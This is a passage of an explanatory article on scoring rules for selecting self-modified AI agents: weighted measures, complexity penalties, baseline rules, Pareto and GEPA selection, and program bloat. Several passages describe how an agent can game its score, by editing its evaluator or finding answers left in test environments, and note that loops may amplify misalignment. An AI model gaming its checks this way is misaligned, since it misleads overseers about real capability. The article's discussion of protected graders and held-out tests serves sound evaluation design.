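# Choosing among self-modified AI systems by score: weighted measures, complexity penalties, baseline rules and how the score gets gamed

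## What is being scored when an AI system modifies itself?

A self-modifying AI system is one that takes part in changing its own prompts, code or training. Usually a language model proposes a change, other software runs the changed version on a set of test tasks, and a rule based on the results determines whether the change stays. The process then repeats. The idea is decades old, but it became practical for language-model agents around 2025, once models could program well enough to edit the software that runs them. These agents mostly edit their harness, which is the prompts, code, tools and control flow around a language model whose weights (the numbers learned in training) stay fixed.

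In such a loop, the score determines which changes are kept, without anyone having to approve each one by hand. What designers include in the score or leave out therefore shapes the system that results after many rounds.

### One turn of the loop

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran such a loop on a coding agent, a Python repository that drives a frozen language model. The agent starts with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each turn, the software picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. The parent reads its test logs, proposes one feature to add (say, a way to replace a single string instead of overwriting a whole file) and writes that feature into a copy of its own code. This modified copy is the candidate, a version the system has proposed but not yet adopted.

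The candidate then attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, where automated tests check each fix. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it gets another 140. Its score is the share of tasks it solves.

The acceptance rule then determines whether a candidate is adopted, kept for later or thrown away. The rule is lax here, since any candidate that compiles and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Candidates with higher scores are then more likely to become parents.

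Other loops are stricter. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic loop in which new candidates compete with the incumbent (the version now in use) on the same tasks, and the highest score wins. Under this baseline rule, the incumbent stays until a candidate outscores it. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), every version stays in an archive, but the best scorer so far writes the next edit.

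A self-modifying system has a proposer that writes changes, an evaluator (the tasks, the grading code and the arithmetic that yields a score), an acceptance rule, and an incumbent or an archive to compare against. The system can usually edit at least part of the proposer, and little else. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent rewrites the code it uses to make further edits, but it cannot change how the archive is maintained, how parents are chosen, or how old test logs are turned into an instruction for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that last step editable too, but the evaluation protocol, the underlying model and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents stayed fixed.

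A system that can edit its evaluator can raise its score without getting better at anything, so *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) makes it a rule to keep grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox.

A loop can also run without a task score. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), agents rewrote their whole repository for ten generations, guided only by records of earlier rewrites. The paper compares the results with two searches that used scores on ten development tasks. With GPT models, on 110 other SWE-bench tasks, the initial agent solved 76.4%, the two score-guided searches reached 77.3% and 76.4%, and the two SelfSearch agents reached 78.2% and 75.5%. Each task is worth 0.9 percentage points, so these results differ by at most three tasks. With DeepSeek models, the better score-guided search rose from 81.8% to 86.4%, and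 both SelfSearch agents reached 87.3%. The ten-task score added very little here, so when results rise in a scored loop, some of the gain may come from a capable proposer rather than from selection.

### The general form of the score

Many of these scores and rules are variations on one pattern:

$$S(c) = w_1 q_1(c) + w_2 q_2(c) + \dots + w_n q_n(c) - \lambda K(c)$$

$$\text{adopt } c \text{ if } S(c) > S(b) + m$$

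Here $c$ is the candidate and $b$ the incumbent. Each $q_i$ is a quality measure on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the share of tasks solved, and its weight $w_i$ sets how much it counts. The complexity penalty is $\lambda K(c)$, where $K$ measures complexity, for instance in thousands of lines of code, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit. The first line is the fitness function, the rule that turns measurements into the score. The second line is the baseline rule, where $m$ is the margin by which a candidate has to outscore the incumbent.

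Suppose the score for two invented candidates gives tasks solved a weight of 0.8 and the unspent share of a token budget a weight of 0.2. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and users pay by the token. Each thousand lines of code lowers the score by 0.02, and the margin is 0.01.

| | Tasks solved | Budget unspent | Thousand lines | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.50 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.420 |
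| Candidate A | 0.56 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.448 |
| Candidate B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.380 |

A candidate must score above 0.430 to be accepted. A is accepted, and B is rejected even though it solves the most tasks. If the designer sets the penalty on code length to zero, B wins with 0.580 to A's 0.568. Both candidates behave exactly as before, and only the penalty has changed. Under the original penalty, a candidate with a thousand extra lines must solve 2.5 percentage points more tasks to keep the same score.

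Published systems rarely use every term. Robeyns and colleagues add up benchmark performance, dollar cost and running time, but include no term for complexity. Shah and Kathrotia maximise the share of tasks solved under a fixed cap on tokens, and also check against the starting harness.

Their experiment illustrates how much the choice matters. They tested evolved harnesses on 40 held-out bug-fixing tasks, which the loop never used for selection. A harness from an unrestricted rewrite solved 17 of them, using an average of 451,600 tokens per task. A harness that the loop built one module at a time, under the cap, solved 16 using an average of 46,700 tokens. The unrestricted rewrite wins by one task if only solved tasks count, but it loses badly if token use has even a modest weight in the score.

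### From proof to test

Picking programs by score comes from genetic programming, which John Koza turned into a research field around 1990. A computer keeps a population of small programs, runs each on test cases, and breeds the next generation from the best performers by mutating them and swapping pieces between them. Programs are chosen to breed by a score called fitness, so a program can survive without anyone understanding why it works. Complexity penalties also have roots in genetic programming, because evolved programs tended to accumulate useless code.

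Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set the opposite standard. His machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has found a formal proof that the rewrite is useful. Useful means that it raises a utility function, typically the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

The machine is in state $s$, its environment is in state $Env$, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's lifetime. $E_\mu$ averages over the ways the environment might behave. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program, the utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. A search program then tries pairs of a rewrite and a proof until it proves that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the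 code alone.

"Leaving the code alone" includes continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so a valid proof shows that making the change now is better than waiting. This is why Schmidhuber can call such a change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources. However, the machine ignores every improvement it cannot prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system of this strength leaves some truths unprovable, and a machine with limited time and memory will miss many more.

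For a language-model agent, such proofs are out of reach in practice. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues point out that extra tools ought to help a coding agent, but a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Whether the tool helps depends on how the model was trained, and nobody has axioms for that, so Zhang and colleagues run the candidate and see how it performs. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) explain that designers lack a sufficiently exact model of a complex learning system, and therefore a proof built on it. Formal reasoning can handle uncertainty itself, since the formula above already averages over possible environments.

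Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test, and they spell out what this gives up. The loop may at some point adopt a change that improves nothing, with a probability that the designer caps in advance. Even that cap holds only under assumptions about sampling, for example that the test draws fresh cases from a fixed distribution after the candidate is frozen. The method also gives up the claim to global optimality and no longer compares futures, so a change that scores higher today but closes off better changes later will pass. The generic loop in *RRSI* is less careful, since it has no error limit and takes whichever candidate scores highest.

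### Luck, overfitting and gaming

A test also measures something narrower than what the designers want. They might want an agent that fixes bugs in real projects without breaking anything else, but no benchmark fully captures this intended property. The share of SWE-bench tasks solved is a proxy, a measurable substitute for it. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety and robustness, the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. Their design also relies on a second proxy, since it treats skill at benchmark coding as evidence of skill at self-modification.

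There is a further gap between the proxy and the number on the screen. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, define an agent's expected utility as

$$U(a) = E_{\tau \sim D}[r(a, \tau)],$$

where $r(a,\tau)$ is 1 if agent $a$ solves task $\tau$ and 0 if it fails, and the average runs over the whole distribution $D$ of possible tasks. What the loop has in hand is a count of successes on the tasks the agent happened to run. A high count can therefore mislead in more than one way.

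A modified system's higher score may be due to luck. Language models give different answers on different runs, so the same candidate's score varies, and picking the highest scorer among many candidates favours those that had lucky runs. More runs can reveal this. Xia and colleagues evaluated their starting harness repeatedly before any evolution to measure how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

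Repeat runs on the same tasks cannot reveal overfitting, because an overfitted candidate really does solve those tasks reliably and fails on others. This usually happens because the proposer works from results on the same tasks every round, so its edits come to fit the quirks of those tasks. When Xia and colleagues moved harnesses from earlier methods to unfamiliar office-work benchmarks, little of the gain remained, and several did worse than the harness they had started from. The remedy is to test on tasks that no part of the loop has read, as *Beneath the Diff* (2026) does with its blind test sets. For instance, a model that trains on one collection of school mathematics problems is tested once on a different collection, where a real gain in skill should carry over.

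Fresh tasks may not help against gaming, which means raising the score without improving the intended property. Suppose an agent learns to look for answers left in the test environment. If the new tasks have the same leak, the trick works on them too. Someone has to check how the candidate earned its score, or remove the leak. Shah and Kathrotia therefore prescribe sealed test environments and protected graders, in addition to the small edits and held-out tasks they prescribe against overfitting.

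On real data, the causes of a score change are hard to tell apart. One edit in their experiment raised the number of turns the agent could take from 12 to 18. Its score jumped on the 12 development tasks but fell on the 8 validation tasks, and the acceptance rule rejected it. This looks like overfitting, but each validation task is worth 12.5 points, so luck could also explain the drop. The unrestricted rewrite raised the limit to 28 turns, along with many other changes, and did well on held-out tasks, which is some reason to doubt that longer runs caused the drop. The edit also exceeded the token cap, which was enough to reject it whatever caused the drop.

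### What the loop changes today

Most published loops change only the harness, which can improve scores substantially. Liu and colleagues raised an open-weight model's score on Polyglot, a coding benchmark in several programming languages, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model's weights.

Some loops edit training code instead. In Andrej Karpathy's AutoResearch, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, an agent modifies a training script, trains a model for a few minutes, and keeps the change if the validation metric improves. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) applies the same baseline rule to experiments with model architectures. The *Guide* credits the method's success to a signal that is "scalar and unambiguous". This signal shows whether the result improved, but the modification may not be the cause, since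 chance can also move the result of one short training run. In public logs of such loops, Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, found that the share of helpful modifications fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards.

Several 2026 systems do change weights. In May, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) wrote in *SIA* that theirs was the only system they knew of that updated harness and weights in a single loop. By autumn, *CoTrace* (2026) and *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) each listed several. SIA's largest reported gain was on a test of classifying Chinese criminal cases, where harness edits stalled at 50.0% and training the weights raised the score to 70.1%. Some of those 20 points may be overfitting, because the training reward came from running solutions against the same test split used for the reported result.

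*Evo²* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the proposer but not the model that performs the tasks. The proposer's reward for an edit is the new harness's score minus the previous one's. If the score has a flaw, this reward would train the proposer to write more edits that exploit it.

In both *SIA* and *Evo²* the score acts on the weights through training. Wu and colleagues apply an acceptance rule to the weights themselves. Each candidate is a checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) that replaces the current one only if it passes the statistical test. Their image-classification run had only two attempts, one adopted and one rejected, so it shows that the procedure can run but gives little evidence of how often it errs. They also point out that passing the test certifies only that checkpoint; the same training recipe could still produce a worse model on another run.

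## How are several quality measures traded off against each other?

A change to an agent can make it solve more tasks but cost more to run, or make it faster but less secure. The loop then needs a rule for deciding whether the gain outweighs the loss. Designers usually either combine the measures into a weighted sum or compare candidates on each measure separately.

### Weights as exchange rates

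Robeyns and colleagues add the measures up. They rank the versions of their Self-Improving Coding Agent by the utility

$$U = 0.5\,p_{score} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p_{cost}}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p_{time}}{300}\right)\right)$$

Here $p_{score}$ is the benchmark score on a scale from 0 to 1, $p_{cost}$ is the cost per problem in dollars, and $p_{time}$ is the running time per problem in seconds.

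The weights determine how much a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. Raising the benchmark score by one percentage point adds 0.005 to the overall score, as does saving 20 cents or 6 seconds per problem. If an edit makes the agent a dollar more expensive per problem and no faster, it has to raise the benchmark score by more than five points to increase the overall score.

The number of points a dollar or a second is worth depends as much on the caps of 10 dollars and 300 seconds as on the weights. With a cap of 5 dollars and the same weight, a dollar would be worth ten points. The caps also put cost and time on the same scale as the benchmark score, so one very expensive or slow problem cannot outweigh everything else. The drawback is that going further over a cap does not lower the score, so a problem that costs 50 dollars scores no worse than one that costs 10.

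Dividing each measure by its value for the starting program also puts the measures on one scale, with all of them beginning at 1.0. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, part of the user guide to AlphaEvolve (a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs by score), recommends this method. The weights then apply to relative changes. With equal weights, a 10% cut in running time makes up for a 10% drop in accuracy, both relative to the starting values.

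A weight also has little effect if the candidates hardly differ on that measure. Cost and time both carry a weight of 0.25 in the coding agent's utility. Across the published run, average cost ranged from 1.58 to 2.70 dollars, which moves utility by 0.028. Average time ranged from 104 to 151 seconds, which moves it by 0.040. Mean accuracy over the four benchmarks moves it by 0.073. (These figures, like the other calculations on this run below, are rough arithmetic from the published averages, not results that the paper reports.)

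### What an idle agent earns

An agent that does nothing scores zero on the benchmark but gets full marks for cost and time, so its utility is 0.5. An agent that solves every problem but uses the full $10 and 300 seconds also gets 0.5.

In practice the second agent may do worse. The evaluator cancels a run at 300 seconds and halves its utility, which Robeyns and colleagues describe as partial credit for work done before the timeout. An agent that had solved everything but was still running at the limit would get 0.25, half of what the idle agent gets. The formula has no other penalty for failure. An agent that answers wrongly loses the benchmark points but keeps the credit for any cost and time it saved.

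Whether this matters depends on how hard the benchmarks are. The starting agent spent $1.91 and 130 seconds on an average problem, which lowered its utility by 0.156, so it needed a benchmark score above 31% to beat an idle agent. Its mean over the four benchmarks was about 50%. But it scored only 17% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. With that benchmark alone and the same spending, the idle agent would have had the higher utility, 0.50 to 0.43. The easier tests, above all a file-editing test on which the agent scored 82%, raised its mean enough to keep it ahead of an idle agent.

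The run itself went well. It took 15 iterations and about 7,000 dollars in model fees.

| | Starting agent | Iteration 14 | Iteration 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 problems) | 17% | 53% | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench (competition-style programming) | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| File editing | 82% | 94% | 91% |
| Finding where code symbols are defined | 35% | 34% | 40% |
| Cost per problem (dollars) | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.70 |
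| Time per problem (seconds) | 130 | 117 | 115 |

The SWE-bench score fell from 44% to 27% at iteration 13 before jumping to its peak. Robeyns and colleagues describe edits that added real tools, such as one that changes part of a file instead of overwriting it and one that looks up symbols in a parsed version of the code. They also say that the five-minute limit probably held down the early benchmark scores, and that much of the initial improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing. Speed therefore counts twice in this utility, once in its own term and again in the benchmark score, because a faster agent finishes more problems before the timeout.

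### Products, minimums, priorities and limits

A weighted sum is only one way to combine measures. For two measures $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 1, the common rules differ in how much a gain on one can offset a loss on the other.

| Rule | How it ranks candidates | What a gain can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $w a + (1-w) b$ | A loss on the other measure, at a fixed rate |
| Product | $a \times b$ | A loss on the other measure, in proportion, but never a fall to zero |
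| Minimum | $\min(a, b)$ | A gain on the weaker measure buys a loss on the stronger one, as long as the lower of the two still rises |
| Strict priority | By $a$, and by $b$ only if $a$ is tied | Any gain on $a$ buys any loss on $b$, and never the reverse |
| Hard constraint | By $b$, among candidates with $a$ above a floor | A gain on $b$ buys a loss on $a$, but only down to the floor |

Under all of these rules, even the minimum, a gain on one measure can offset some loss on another. If a candidate moves from (0.4, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.5), its second measure falls by almost half, but its minimum score rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

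The last four rules would all deal with the idle agent, provided that solving tasks is ranked first or is the measure given a minimum. But if Robeyns and colleagues had multiplied their three terms, the agent that solves every task but reaches both caps would also have scored zero.

Google Cloud's guide advises against multiplying measures together, because a small change in a denominator can change the score sharply. This is a good reason to avoid ratios such as accuracy divided by running time, but it does not apply to a product of measures that all stay between 0 and 1. The same guide shows how a weighted sum can give one measure strict priority over another. For a program that plays matches, it suggests adding the number of matches won to $w$ times the share of available points scored, with $w$ below 1. The points term is then always less than one win, so a program that wins more matches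 always gets a higher score.

This trick works only if candidates often tie on the first measure. If that measure is a noisy average with three decimals, ties are rare and the second measure almost never affects the choice.

Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends making correctness a hard constraint instead of giving it a weight, so a wrong program gets a failing score however fast or cheap it is.

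### Dominance, and what no weights can select

The alternative to all of these formulas is to accept only comparisons that nobody could dispute. Candidate $x$ dominates candidate $y$ if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one:

$$q_i(x) \ge q_i(y) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad q_j(x) > q_j(y) \text{ for some } j$$

The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. Among the 16 versions in the coding agent's run, judged by mean accuracy, cost and time, only three are on it:

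| Iteration | Mean accuracy | Cost (dollars) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.00% | 1.77 | 107.0 |
| 12 | 59.25% | 1.58 | 103.9 |
| 15 | 63.25% | 1.70 | 114.5 |

Iteration 15 has the highest utility of the three, at about 0.68. Some other weights would rank iteration 12 first, but none would rank iteration 10 first.

A weighted sum can fail to select a balanced candidate whatever the weights, even when no other candidate dominates it. Suppose three candidates score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two measures. Neither of the first two dominates the third, since each scores lower than it on one measure. With weight $w$ on the first measure and $1-w$ on the second, the weighted sums are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so one of the first two candidates always wins. Ranking by the product or the minimum of the two scores would select the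 third.

Iteration 10 is in the same position. An average of iterations 12 and 15 that counts iteration 12 three times has an accuracy of 60.25%, a cost of $1.61 and a time of 106.6 seconds, which is better than iteration 10 on all three measures. The weighted sum of that average is the same average of the two iterations' weighted sums, so at least one of the two must outscore iteration 10 whatever the weights. The differences are too small to conclude that iteration 10 was a valuable system that got missed, but the blind spot does occur in real data.

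In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for writing code that is both correct and secure. They repeat the standard objection that a weighted sum misses parts of the Pareto front, but report that better harnesses often improved both measures together on their benchmarks. They worry more that a weighted sum gives up a point on one measure whenever a point on the other is easier to gain.

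### Sorting by dominance

Dominance alone leaves many pairs of candidates unranked, and a loop with limited room still has to discard some. The classic solution is NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. For a population of $N$ it works like this:

1. Put the $N$ current candidates and their $N$ offspring into one pool.
2. Find the candidates that nothing in the pool dominates. These get rank 1.
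3. Set them aside and find the candidates that nothing in the remainder dominates. These get rank 2. Continue until every candidate has a rank.
4. Fill the $N$ places in the next generation, starting with rank 1.
5. If a rank has more members than there are places left, prefer those with few close neighbours. For each measure, take the gap between a candidate's two neighbours and divide it by the full range of that measure, then add up the results. This sum is the crowding distance. Candidates at either end of a range get an infinite distance, so they go first.
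6. To choose a parent, draw two candidates at random and take the one with the better rank, or the larger crowding distance if their ranks are equal.

Here is an invented pool of six candidates competing for three places:

| Scores | Rank | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | infinite |
| (0, 1) | 1 | infinite |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 1 | 1.10 |
| (0.45, 0.35) | 1 | 1.00 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 2 | not needed |
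| (0.2, 0.1) | 3 | not needed |

The first three survive, including the balanced candidate that no weighted sum would select. With only two places, the extreme candidates would have filled both.

### Where Pareto selection stops selecting

The more measures there are, the fewer candidates dominate one another. Suppose 100 candidates have random scores on two independent measures and are ranked from best to worst on the first. The candidate in position $k$ is undominated only if it beats all those above it on the second measure, which has probability $1/k$. The expected size of the front, the set of undominated candidates, is therefore $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{100}$, or about 5. Extending the calculation gives about 14 for three measures, 28 for four and 44 for five. These figures are calculated, not experimental, and real measures are seldom independent. The front is smaller when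 measures rise together and larger when they conflict.

The coding agent's run shows the same effect. Three of its 16 versions are undominated when the four benchmarks are averaged into one measure, and nine are when each benchmark counts separately. One of the nine is iteration 13, whose SWE-bench score had just dropped by 17 points. It is undominated because no version that matched it at finding symbols was as cheap.

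For this reason, Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* advises AlphaEvolve users to keep to three to five measures, though by the calculation above five is already high. With more, almost every program is best on some measure, and the search mostly breeds from programs that excel on a trivial or noisy one.

A useless candidate can stay on the Pareto front because nothing beats it on one measure. If program size is a measure, the empty program is always on the front because nothing is smaller. The idle coding agent would be there too, since nothing beats it on cost or time. A front therefore needs a minimum standard on at least one measure to keep such candidates out.

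A Pareto front is a set of agents, but a user normally runs only one. Someone still has to choose one from the front using weights, priorities or judgement, though they can do so after seeing the options.

### Keeping prompts that are best at something

The best-known use of the idea in language-model systems compares candidates on each task instead of on each quality measure. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves a system's prompts without changing its model weights. It uses only one kind of score but treats each validation task as a separate measure.

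GEPA lists every prompt that has or ties for the best score on at least one task, then drops any that another prompt on the list dominates. It picks a parent from the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which that prompt is best. The parent attempts a small batch of training tasks, and a language model reads the transcripts and feedback and rewrites one of the prompts. If the child does better than its parent on the same batch, it joins the pool and GEPA scores it on all the validation tasks. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score.

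The Pareto front only determines which prompts can be parents of new ones. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which builds on the method, notes that a prompt dropped from the list of possible parents stays in the pool. The final prompt is chosen by its average score, with every task weighted equally.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the selection rule with two alternatives, keeping the rest of the system fixed. One alternative always derives new prompts from the prompt with the best average score, and the other, beam search, keeps the four best prompts. They used Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, and benchmarks that cover answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA), following instructions (IFBench), checking claims (HoVer) and delegating work without leaking private data (PUPA).

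| Parent selection | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 48.84 |
| Best average only | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 54.89 |
| Beam search | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 53.95 |
| Best on at least one task | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 61.28 |

Breeding only from the best prompt raised scores by an average of 6.05 points, while GEPA's rule raised them by 12.44 and scored higher on all four benchmarks. On IFBench, breeding only from the best prompt finished below the starting point. In the search that Agrawal and colleagues illustrate, that strategy found one improvement early and then used up its budget on failed attempts to refine it. This is good evidence for keeping several parents, though it comes from one small model.

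*Beneath the Surface* (2026), a comparison of methods for evolving agents, similarly argues that the rule helps because it keeps specialists available that selection by average alone would pass over. The paper also applied GEPA to whole harnesses, and on a benchmark of command-line tasks the winning version included changes to both the harness code and the prompts. By contrast, SkillOpt, another optimiser of written instructions, accepts an edit only if a single score on a separate set of tasks beats the best score so far, according to *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026).

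GEPA's rule can miss good all-round prompts, which is nearly the reverse of the weighted sum's weakness. Suppose three prompts each score 1 on a different task and 0 on the other two, while a fourth scores 0.9 on all three. The fourth has by far the best average and no other prompt dominates it, but it never becomes a parent because it doesn't have the top score on any task. It could still win the final selection. The problem mostly disappears when tasks are scored pass or fail, because every prompt that solves a task ties for the top score on it.

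*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports a related benefit from optimising several real quality measures, which often improves the result even when only one of them matters. The paper suggests that programs that excel by different standards tend to have different structures. Including such a mixture in the language model's prompt may lead it to propose more varied programs, some of which may do well on the target measure. The paper introduces this explanation with "perhaps", and it would also account for GEPA's result.

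Google Cloud's user guide, by contrast, warns that giving AlphaEvolve separate scores for five benchmarks can lead to overfitting on some of them, and reports that passing only the sum generalised better to new benchmarks. The guide gives no figures, so this is weaker evidence than GEPA's experiment. The two findings are compatible if separate scores are useful for finding varied parents but risky for choosing the winner, and GEPA divides the two tasks in roughly this way.

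### Direct comparisons in 2026

*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares a Pareto archive with a weighted sum. Each candidate is a short set of working instructions that a language model writes for a single request, such as planning a trip. The agent's model and tools stay the same. Each candidate gets a task score for the constraints it meets, a trajectory score for how well it uses its tools, and a risk score for how much untrusted text in the tool results influenced it.

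Every request allows seven runs. MOAE starts with one and then makes two rounds of three new candidates, each round aiming one candidate at each measure. It keeps the undominated ones as possible parents. The weighted-sum search keeps a new candidate only if its sum beats its parent's. These are the results on 180 travel requests with the model Gemma-4-31B:

| Method | Task | Trajectory | Risk (lower is better) |
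|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent, one run | 0.748 | 0.962 | 0.304 |
| Unmodified agent, best of seven runs | 0.816 | 0.967 | 0.280 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.792 | 0.972 | 0.207 |
| Weighted sum, half on task | 0.814 | 0.968 | 0.236 |
| Weighted sum, half on trajectory | 0.781 | 0.980 | 0.224 |
| Weighted sum, half on safety | 0.742 | 0.958 | 0.142 |
| MOAE | 0.844 | 0.974 | 0.208 |

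MOAE dominates the task-heavy weighting and comes within 0.001 of dominating the equal weighting. Each of the other two weightings beats MOAE on the measure it favours. Jiang and colleagues say the results do not show that MOAE has an advantage over every possible weighting.

There are also reasons to doubt that the archive produced the difference. The equal-weight search was a weak baseline, with lower task scores than seven plain runs of the unmodified agent on all three models tested. For every method, the final candidate was chosen by discarding anything worse than the first run on task score or risk, then ranking the rest by trajectory, safety and task, in that order. The equal-weight search therefore optimized a different criterion from the one used to choose its final candidate. Its final candidate also had to come from those it had accepted, while MOAE's could come from all seven.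 When Jiang and colleagues removed the archive from MOAE, its gain in task score fell only from 0.096 to 0.087, whereas removing the targeted rewriting of instructions cut it to 0.044.

The experiment gives stronger support for postponing the choice until after the search. Picking the Gemma candidate with the best task score for each request gives a task score of 0.871 and a risk of 0.247. Picking the lowest-risk candidate from the same set reduces the risk to 0.063, but the task score drops to 0.650, well below the unmodified agent's. A user can compare these options after one search, whereas a weighted sum generally needs a new search for each set of weights.

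Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessPro*, offer users such a choice between pass rate and cost. After each round they discard every harness that passes fewer validation tasks than the starting one, then every harness that another dominates. From the rest they pick three, called lite, medium and heavy, by minimising

$$J(h) = \alpha\, d_{perf}(h)^2 + \beta\, d_{cost}(h)^2$$

Here $d_{perf}$ is a harness's distance from the best pass rate and $d_{cost}$ is its distance from the lowest cost, each as a fraction of that measure's range among the surviving harnesses. The three modes use different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

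The weights affect the choice more than the name Pareto suggests. As long as both weights are positive, a dominated harness can never have the lowest $J$, so discarding dominated harnesses beforehand affects the choice only by changing the ranges. The ranges also change from round to round, which changes how many dollars a percentage point is worth.

A single price per point is hard to set in advance because, in these results, the cost of an extra point differs between benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, the starting harness passed 69.5% at 0.89 dollars per task. The medium harness passed 76.3% at 0.56 dollars and the heavy one 80.8% at 0.72, so each point gained by going from medium to heavy cost about 4 cents. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, the same change raised the pass rate from 79.0% to 80.7% and the cost from 1.26 to 1.97 dollars, or about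 42 cents a point. The coding agent's weights imply a price of 20 cents a point. At that price, leaving time aside, a user would pick the heavy harness for Terminal-Bench 2 and the medium one for SWE-Bench Pro.

Some of the saving did not depend on selection. Telling the proposer what to economise on can evidently save a good deal before any rule compares the results. Pan and colleagues took an earlier method that pursues only the pass rate and told its proposer to lower cost as well. On Terminal-Bench 2, the cost fell from $1.09 to $0.79, and the pass rate fell by 1.7 points, which is one task out of 59. Repeating the process for several rounds brought the pass rate back to 76.3% at a cost of $0.82.

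Yu and colleagues use many weightings at once. Each weighting has its own incumbent, and scores a candidate $c$ by its largest weighted shortfall from the best values seen so far:

$$g(c) = \max_j \lambda_j \left| z_j - q_j(c) \right|$$

Here $z_j$ is the best value yet on measure $j$, $\lambda_j$ is the weight, and a lower result is better. With equal weights, the candidates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the earlier example each get 0.5 and (0.4, 0.4) gets 0.3, so the rule selects the balanced candidate. A new harness can replace up to two incumbents with similar weightings, so one that is only better at passing tests doesn't replace an incumbent weighted towards security. For deployment, Yu and colleagues pick the harness with the highest minimum of the two measures.

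The full system beat earlier methods by more than 10% on both secure-coding benchmarks, and a version with a plain weighted sum did worse. The paper does not attribute the gain to the scoring rule alone, since the full system also evolves general and benchmark-specific parts of the harness separately and combines them for each task.

Yu and colleagues also point out a problem with any rule built on separate averages. Suppose a harness writes working code on 70% of tasks and secure code on 70%. The share of tasks where the code both works and is secure could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how much the two sets overlap, and code with only one of these properties is of little use. Yu and colleagues still search on the separate rates, because the proposer can use them to identify which property failed, but their headline result is the combined share.

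## How does a complexity penalty work, and how large should it be?

People want code that works and is secure, but few want a small agent for its own sake. Designers worry about size because a loop that ignores it tends to produce programs that keep growing.

### Bloat

Genetic programming researchers noticed in the early 1990s that the average program in a population would stay about the same size for some generations and then grow quickly, usually without a significant rise in fitness. They call growth without such a rise "bloat". Not all growth is bloat, because runs usually start from small random programs that may have to grow before they can solve anything. Bloated programs take longer to run and are harder to understand. They also slow the search, since a mutation inside code that never runs changes nothing.

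The standard explanations depend on how these programs breed. Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree, with operations at the branching points and inputs or constants at the ends. Its size is the number of nodes. In crossover, the software cuts a random subtree out of one parent and puts a random subtree from another parent in its place. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, describe five explanations and find no consensus among practitioners:

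- If the cut falls in inactive code, the child works as well as its parent. Fit programs with a lot of inactive code therefore leave more fit descendants.
- Inactive code tends to sit in small subtrees near the ends of the tree. Replacing one of these with a larger subtree does no harm, so the children that keep their parent's fitness are larger on average.
- More generally, the depth of a change is correlated with the fitness of the child, which extends the previous argument beyond inactive code.
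- Far more long programs than short ones have any given fitness. Once improvements become rare, the search drifts among equally good programs, and most of those are longer.
- Crossover leaves the average size unchanged but produces many tiny programs. These can't solve the problem, so the programs that go on to breed are larger than average.

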